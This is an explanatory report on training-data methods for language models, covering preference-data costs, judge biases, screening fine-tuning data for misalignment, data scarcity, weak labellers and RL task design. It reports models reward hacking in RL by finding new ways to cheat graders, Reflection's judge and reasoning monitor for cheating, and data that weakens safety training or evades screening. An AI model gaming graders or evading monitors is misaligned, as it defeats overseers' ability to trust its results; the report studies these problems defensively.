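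DPO has no separate reward model, and its original paper left open how over-optimisation would appear. Olmo 3's peaks are one sign of it. Curci and colleagues found another sign in a student trained on data from a single pair of models, which separated chosen from rejected responses more accurately and by larger margins but did worse on tests. High scores on reward model benchmarks can also be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that raising a reward model's score on the popular RewardBench from about 80 to over 90 didn't reliably improve its scores on newer benchmarks.

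Over-optimisation is less of a risk when a program can check the answers. Olmo 3's developers removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model during reinforcement learning and saw no over-optimisation, although a model rather than a program judged some of the chat tasks.

### Judge biases and the remaining human work

Curci and colleagues cite studies showing that length and formatting influence model judges, and that these judges favour text similar to their own. Judges may also prefer the response they see first, so Liu and colleagues randomised the order.

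Olmo 3's preference pairs had a length bias before filtering. The chosen response was at least 538 tokens longer than the rejected one in a fifth of the GPT-judged pairs, and at least 564 tokens longer in a fifth of the unjudged pairs. Limiting the difference lowered scores on mathematics tests after preference tuning, because long answers help on those tests. But the developers preferred the shorter answers, and the model ended up performing better after reinforcement learning.

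High agreement between automatic labels doesn't show that they are right. Geng and colleagues found that choosing the larger model's response matched GPT-4o's choice in 80.5% of pairs, but they cite an estimate that GPT-4 agrees with people only about 65% of the time. People also disagree with one another, so 100% agreement with them isn't a realistic target.

People in these projects write the principles, label the small sets used to test and guide the judges, and look for problems that benchmarks miss, but they no longer label most of the data. Olmo 3's developers chose their final checkpoints partly by reading the models' answers, a step they call a "vibe test".

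### What preference data costs

Suppose a model with 70 billion parameters writes and judges a million pairs of 500-token responses. By the 2N rule, each token it reads or writes takes 1.4 × 10^11 FLOPs:

| Step | Tokens | FLOPs |
|---|---|---|
| Writing two million responses | 1 billion | 1.4 × 10^20 |
| Judging, at 1,500 tokens per pair | 1.5 billion | 2.1 × 10^20 |
| Total | 2.5 billion | 3.5 × 10^20 |

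The 1,500 tokens are the two responses plus about 500 for the prompt, the instructions and the verdict. The total compute is about 0.006% of the 6.3 × 10^24 FLOPs needed to pretrain the same model on 15 trillion tokens. At the speed reported for REWIRE's generator, which was the same size, writing the responses would take about 900 GPU-hours and cost about $1,800 at $2 per GPU-hour.

Labelling about one million preference pairs by hand, at five minutes each, would take about 83,000 hours, or more than 40 years of full-time work for one person. At an assumed $20 an hour, that would cost about $1.7 million. Labelling the 26 million pairs in Skywork-Reward-V2 at the same speed would take over 2 million hours.

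Generating preference data with long reasoning takes more compute. Olmo 3's reasoning models averaged more than 10,000 tokens per response during reinforcement learning. At that length, generating the million pairs would take about 5.7 × 10^21 FLOPs, or 0.09% of pretraining compute. Reinforcement learning can use far more compute. Reflection used 10,500 GPUs for four weeks, about 7 million GPU-hours, to train Beam with reinforcement learning.

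### Screening post-training data for misalignment

Since compute for preference data is cheap, a developer can afford to check the data carefully before training. Obvious checks are not enough, because harmless-looking examples can weaken a model's safety training. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering*, a different team from the one behind safety reflections, looked for such examples in ordinary instruction data. Their method, LARF, finds the layer of the model that most affects refusals. It then gives each example a score:

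score = similarity to unsafe answers − similarity to refusals

Both similarities compare the model's internal activity at that layer. Before fine-tuning, 3.5% of harmful requests in one test succeeded against Llama 3.1 8B. This rose to 18.5% after fine-tuning on 1,000 random examples from the Alpaca dataset and to 39% after fine-tuning on the 1,000 highest-scoring examples, but fell to zero with the 1,000 lowest-scoring examples. Filtering helped less in more practical settings. On a different safety test, the success rate for Llama 3.1 after training on code was 10.25% with LARF and 14.5% in the random comparison. After training on mathematics, it was 14.5% in both cases.

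A more ambitious approach is to predict what a dataset will do to a model. For *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) built over 5,000 forecasting questions from 17 models, 32 datasets and 16 kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception and sycophancy. Each question asks whether fine-tuning a given model on a given dataset will make one of the behaviours significantly more common. They found the answers by fine-tuning the models and giving them 200 multiple-choice questions about each behaviour.

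Leading models were poor at forecasting whether a behaviour would emerge when they were simply asked. They had AUROCs between 0.48 and 0.65, and models forecasting their own behaviour scored 0.448. AUROC is the probability that a forecaster gives a higher risk to a random case where the behaviour emerged than to a random case where it didn't, so guessing scores 0.5.

The researchers' system scored 0.801 on stronger models and datasets that it had not seen. A model reads samples of the data and rates how consistently they push towards the behaviour and how broadly they push towards misbehaviour. A logistic regression combines these ratings with how often the behaviour emerged in earlier runs and how often the model being trained already shows it, but most of its predictive power comes from the breadth rating.

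The system's forecasts had an average squared error of 0.134. The behaviour emerged in about 22% of test cases, so always predicting 22% would give an error of 0.22 × 0.78, or 0.172. The forecasts are therefore useful, but far from accurate enough to justify approving a dataset without testing the trained model.

Chen and colleagues got mixed results when they used the forecasts to filter data. They removed flagged examples from 1,000 conversations in UltraChat, a real post-training dataset that had already passed OpenAI's content filter. On multiple-choice questions, misalignment rose least with this filter for all four models tested, though a simpler classifier tied with it on one. But the filter didn't consistently beat removing the same number of examples at random. In open-ended conversations with GPT-4.1, misalignment rose by 0.09 with the filter and by 0.13 without it, and the error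 bars overlapped.

Chen and colleagues studied only supervised fine-tuning on 1,000 examples at a time. Preference data may be harder to screen, because the harm can lie in the contrast between responses rather than in any one of them. Chen and colleagues cite work by Bergen and colleagues (2026) that uses a model's internal activity to predict what preference tuning will teach it.

Someone may also design data to get past screening. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, Anthropic, October 2026) showed that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misaligned.

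## Whether data methods keep pace with training runs and alignment work

A data method that works for one training run may fall behind as runs grow. Developers who filter and generate text need enough compute and text, accurate labels, and ways to check the results and to correct mistakes quickly. Researchers have at least rough figures for each of these.

### How fast training runs are growing

The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with an uncertainty range of four- to sixfold. At the fivefold rate, compute doubles about every five months. Epoch AI lists xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOPs, as the largest known training run.

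The computing power used in training runs may not keep growing fivefold a year. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows only 2.5-fold a year, so unless runs also get longer, each would have to use a larger share of the world's chips than the last to keep up that pace.

Some leading models also use less compute than the trend suggests. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used under 10^26 operations. Public estimates had typically been too high. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a LessWrong post, adds that the figure includes reinforcement learning. A reply to the post notes that the largest Claude models could still have used more, since the claim covers only "most" of them.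 If progress comes mainly from better algorithms, the demand for text may grow more slowly than the fivefold trend implies.

### Whether there is enough text

Epoch AI estimates that language datasets grow 3.7-fold a year. Its list includes Chinchilla with 1.4 trillion tokens in March 2022, Llama 3 with 15 trillion in April 2024, and Qwen3 with 36 trillion a year later.

The stock of human text grows far more slowly, perhaps by 7% a year. In *Will we run out of data?*, Villalobos, Ho and colleagues (2024) estimated that people have written about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text, after adjusting for quality and for the value of repeating it. They expected developers to be using all of it by some point between 2026 and 2032, and Epoch AI gives that range 80% confidence. The forecast combines two projections of dataset size, one based on past growth and the other on expected growth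 in compute.

If datasets had kept growing 3.7-fold a year after Qwen3, they would reach 300 trillion tokens around the end of 2026. If they grew in line with the classic scaling law, which calls for about 2.2 times as much text for five times the compute, they would get there about a year later. But the date depends heavily on how many tokens developers use per parameter, as these calculations show:

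| Training compute | Tokens needed at 20 per parameter | Tokens needed at 600 per parameter |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOPs | 18 trillion | 100 trillion |
| 5 × 10^26 FLOPs | 41 trillion | 224 trillion |
| 9 × 10^26 FLOPs | 55 trillion | 300 trillion |
| 2.7 × 10^28 FLOPs | 300 trillion | 1,640 trillion |

At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run would have to be 54 times as large as Grok 4's to use the whole stock, and runs growing fivefold a year would reach that size in about two and a half years. At 600 tokens per parameter, a run less than twice as large as Grok 4's would use the whole stock.

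Beam, a large open model that Reflection trained in 2026, came nowhere near this limit. Its 23.8 trillion training tokens were fewer than Qwen3 used in 2025, and only 13.7 trillion were unique, which is under 5% of the estimated stock. The developers were short of particular kinds of good text rather than text in general, and they repeated code 2.3 times on average, scientific and technical text 2.1 times, and English web pages 1.5 times.

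Reflection also found more text by changing its filters. A standard set of rules would have removed 80 to 88% of the tokens in its collections of web pages about mathematics, code and science, because such rules penalise features that are normal in technical writing, such as unusual symbols. Reflection instead sorted pages by subject before filtering and wrote separate rules for each subject, which saved about 1.8 trillion tokens, or 13% of Beam's unique text. It also converted large numbers of PDF documents into text.

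Reflection's tests support the earlier finding that larger runs need looser filters. The developers divided English web pages into 20 quality bands and tested how many of the best bands to keep. The smallest models did best with the top three and the largest with the top six. The developers kept the top nine for the final run because it would be much longer than any of the tests.

### Whether the compute cost stays small

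A classifier or generator of fixed size uses a smaller share of total compute as the trained model grows. If compute grows fivefold a year and the developer follows the classic scaling law, the model grows about 2.2-fold a year, so the classifier's or generator's share falls by more than half each year. In the earlier example of a 224-million-parameter classifier reading a large pool, the share would fall from 3.7% to about 0.7% in two years.

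This decline depends on the number of parameters that process each token, which developers often keep low to save on running costs. Beam uses only about 5% of its parameters on each token, so by the 6ND rule its pretraining took about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs. Running the same small classifier on the 111 trillion tokens in Beam's web pool, which excludes non-English pages, would take about 1.5% of that compute. Deduplication and simple rules cut the pool to 19.5 trillion tokens, and classifying only those would take about 0.3%. Running a judge with 70 billion parameters on the full pool would take nearly five times Beam's pretraining compute. Reflection used its judge models only on samples and trained small classifiers for the rest.

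Filtering compute also stops falling relative to training compute if the judge model has to grow with the trained model. A developer might need a larger judge if bigger models can learn harmful skills from hints that a small judge overlooks. If the judge is always a tenth the size of the trained model, reading a pool as large as the training text takes 3.3% as much compute as training, however large the model becomes. Reading a pool 50 times as large takes 167%.

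Long agent transcripts raise the cost further. In reinforcement learning, generating a token and then training on it takes about 8N FLOPs. A judge with n parameters uses 2n to read the token, so checking every token adds

2n / (8N) = n / (4N)

to the compute. A judge as large as the model adds 25%, and three such judges add 75%. The added GPU time is probably smaller, because a judge can read many tokens at once while the model has to write them one by one.

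Reflection reduced the work of judging by checking only some of the output. For software tasks, a judge looked for cheating only in attempts that had passed the automatic tests, and it saw only the final code change. The judge had much less to read but couldn't see how the model reached its result. The developers therefore also monitored the model's written reasoning for signs that it intended to cheat, but did not train the model on what they found.

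### The labeller gap

Most safety filters learn from labels produced by a model much stronger than the one being trained. Rathi and Radford, for example, used Claude models and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model to label text for models of at most 1.8 billion parameters. They acknowledge that much stronger labellers get harder to find as the models being trained grow. A company training the world's most capable model has no stronger model to label its data.

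An older labelling model may be good enough for some filters. A model can recognise a page about virology without being able to design a virus, so last year's model could still label pages by subject. It would have more trouble recognising a harmless-looking passage from which a more capable model could work out something dangerous. It might also miss text that teaches subtle deception.

Burns and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, studied a more general form of this problem. They trained strong models on labels from weaker ones and found that the strong models often outperformed their teachers, which they called weak-to-strong generalisation. When GPT-4 was trained on language tasks with labels from a GPT-2-level model, it performed close to GPT-3.5, but worse than it would have with correct labels.

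Rathi and Radford tested whether filters can benefit from the same effect. They built a weak classifier on a 13-million-parameter model, using up to half of their labelled data, and had it label the other half. They then used those labels to train a stronger classifier built on a 224-million-parameter model. The stronger classifier outperformed the weak one at labelling individual tokens but was consistently worse at labelling whole documents.

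When trained directly on Claude's labels, the document classifier had an F1 score of 0.941 on web text, compared with 0.894 for the token classifier, although the two tasks differ. So a high score with good labels doesn't show that a classifier will perform well with bad ones. The token classifier may be less sensitive to the weak teacher's mistakes because a document provides hundreds of token labels but only one document label, which gives mistakes on tokens more chance to cancel out.

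This experiment only partly answers the concern about frontier models. The weak classifier learned from labels produced by much stronger models, so the method still depended on a strong labeller. The researchers also compared the classifiers' accuracy on a test set, but did not show that a language model trained on the filtered text would lack the knowledge. They leave open how much compute a labeller needs relative to the model it labels for.

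Geng and colleagues found that preference tuning on responses from two weaker models can also improve a stronger one. But the developer has to know which of the two weaker models is better.

The gap is less serious for quality filters, because developers can test the labels by training models on the filtered data. On a small set of pages that Reflection picked to expose mistakes, the DCLM classifier had an AUROC of 0.65 and FineWeb-Edu's had 0.52, barely better than guessing. Reflection's own classifier, trained on labels from a strong model, scored 0.91. When Reflection trained models on each classifier's selection, its own classifier made training 1.35 times as compute-efficient as DCLM's. A safety filter's mistakes, however, may not show up in any test, particularly if the developer doesn't know which dangerous skill to test for.

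### How much people can check

People can look at only samples of training data at this scale. FinePhrase, the open dataset of SmolLM2's rewrites, has 486 billion tokens, which would take one person about 12,000 working years to read at 250 words a minute. Beam's web pool had 97 billion documents after exact copies were removed, and reinforcement learning added over 100 million attempts at tasks. Spending one minute on each attempt would take one person more than 800 working years.

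Sampling works well for common problems. If a reviewer reads 5,000 random documents and finds nothing wrong, the true rate of bad documents is below 0.06%, with 95% confidence. That is enough to show that a filter isn't leaving much spam. But 0.06% of 97 billion documents is 58 million, and a few hundred can be enough to change a model's behaviour.

Developers can find rarer problems by sampling more heavily where they expect them. Reflection did this to test a detector for pages on which its text-recognition model had repeated the same text over and over. The developers included extra pages that looked risky, then weighted each page by the inverse of its chance of selection so that the results still represented the whole collection. They estimated that the detector caught 92% of repetitive pages and 99.3% of severe cases, while wrongly flagging 0.06% of clean pages.

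The weakness of this approach is that it depends on guessing correctly where the problems are. Suppose 10,000 of a million pages look risky. A reviewer checks 500 of these, so each stands for 20 pages, and 500 of the others, so each stands for 1,980. If 100 of the risky pages and one of the others are bad, the estimate is

100 × 20 + 1 × 1,980 = 3,980 bad pages

A single page accounts for half of this total. If the reviewer had happened to miss it, the estimate would have been 2,000.

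Models can help people decide which data to inspect. Reflection's developers improved their subject classifiers by studying pages on which the classifiers disagreed with a judge model. To design filtering rules, they had a judge model rate a few thousand pages per subject, and a program then searched for rules that removed many low-scoring pages. The developers inspected what each promising rule would remove and keep before choosing one.

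This moves the problem to the judge, which also needs checking. Reflection compared its quality judge with a set of hand-labelled pages and reported a Cohen's kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If half the pages were good and half bad, a kappa of 0.82 would mean agreement on about 91% of them. That is good agreement, but the set was small and contained only clear cases. In another test, a judge model ranked about 100 documents, and the developers measured how well their classifiers matched the ranking. This test can't reveal a bias that the judge shares with the model that labelled the training data.

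### How quickly developers can revise

Developers usually choose pretraining data before a run starts. Schmidt and colleagues note that the best current selection methods are mostly static, because remeasuring each example's influence during training would take too much compute. A mistake in a filter therefore normally lasts until the next run.

Epoch AI finds that the length of frontier training runs has grown by a factor of about 1.4 a year since 2020. It argues that runs longer than about nine months are not worthwhile, and the trend would reach that limit around 2027. Reflection pretrained Beam in less than four weeks, but it first tested changes to its data and methods on a series of smaller models with roughly 300 million to 6 billion active parameters. It treated gains in compute efficiency of under 5% as possible noise. To make the tests realistic, it shrank the datasets along with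 the models, so that the small models repeated text as often as Beam would.

Removing too much text is also much easier to correct than removing too little. A developer who has removed too much can train the model further on the missing text. Rathi and Radford found that most of filtering's benefit comes from the early part of training, so a developer who has removed too little can't get the same result by filtering later. If someone identifies a new kind of dangerous text after pretraining, the developer has to rely on refusals and other safeguards until the next model is ready.

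Preference data is much quicker to replace. Generating a million new pairs of responses would take about 900 GPU-hours by the earlier estimate, or roughly an hour on 1,000 GPUs. Labelling, training and testing take longer, but a developer can still finish a new version within days.

Developers can revise a reinforcement learning run while it is in progress. Reflection changed the mix of tasks five times during Beam's run and introduced harder software tasks when the run was 83% complete. When the model found new ways to cheat, Reflection updated the instructions for the judge that checked for cheating. It also removed tasks after seeing models exploit them in earlier experiments.

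### How post-training has grown

Two recent open models show how much post-training can vary in size:

| | Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters (2025) | Beam, 501 billion parameters (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main steps after base training | Fine-tuning, preference tuning, reinforcement learning | Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning for two separate models, then merging them |
| Time | 9 of 56 days | Four weeks for the main reinforcement learning run |
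| Compute | Under 10% of the total | At least 1.7 times as many GPU-hours as pretraining |

The last figure for Beam compares 10,500 GPUs over four weeks with 6,144 GPUs of the same kind over just under four weeks. Beam shows that post-training can now take more GPU time than pretraining, though two developers with very different budgets don't establish a trend.

Reflection trained one model for reasoning and long tasks and another for safe behaviour. It then trained the final model to imitate both, using text that the final model wrote itself. The safety training included long conversations, attempted jailbreaks and tool-use tasks, so it covered far more situations than single questions and answers would.

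Measures based on pretraining don't capture this growth. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed pretraining loss as one basis for limits on frontier models, but Kaplan points out that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. A model could improve a great deal in post-training while its pretraining loss stayed the same.

Reinforcement learning also requires developers to prepare tasks, rather than the finished responses that make up a preference dataset. Each task contains a problem, a grader that scores what the model does, and often a working environment such as a folder of code. The model writes the training text during the run, so developers can't filter it beforehand and have to check the tasks and graders instead.

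Reflection started with several million tasks, which it took from open-source projects, bought from vendors or generated with models, and kept nearly one million. It rejected tasks if the instructions were missing, if the grader gave the same answer different scores, or if the model always failed or always succeeded. It also checked why a task was hard, since a model may fail only because a website is unavailable or a time limit is too strict. Tasks from vendors were good but expensive, so Reflection built its own systems to generate them.

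A bad task can do more damage than a bad preference pair. Beam made over 100 million attempts at about one million tasks, or roughly 100 attempts per task on average. If a grader accepts a form of cheating, the model has many chances to find it and is rewarded each time it does.

### Reasons for optimism and doubt

In the optimistic case, better models make data work easier because they write better labels and catch more errors, and they may also learn more from the same safety data. When Reflection increased its safety model from 100 billion to 501 billion parameters and kept the same safety training setup, refusals of harmless requests fell by 48.7%. Baines and colleagues also found that larger models didn't clearly need more text about a set of rules to learn to follow those rules. Rathi and Radford expect that if filtering misses some dangerous text, advanced models will still have to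 reason at length in writing before they can use it, which would give monitoring systems more to detect.

Sceptics can point out that these successes involve problems developers already knew how to recognise. When the model found new ways to cheat during Beam's training, the developers were able to update the judge because someone noticed the cheating. A more capable model might cheat in ways that neither the judge nor the developers recognise, and longer runs would give it more opportunities. Developers have good reason to make these runs longer, since Reflection saw no plateau in Beam's scores as it added compute. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering may also stop improving with scale.

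The optimistic case is stronger for data that developers choose to improve capability, because bad choices usually lower test scores and developers can then correct them. For safety data, the most important missing evidence is how filters perform when the labeller is weaker than the model being trained. Researchers could test this by training a labeller of fixed size without help from stronger models, then using its labels to filter training text for a series of increasingly large models, up to sizes well beyond the labeller's. If the largest models still lacked the filtered knowledge, the gap between labeller and model would be much less of a concern.
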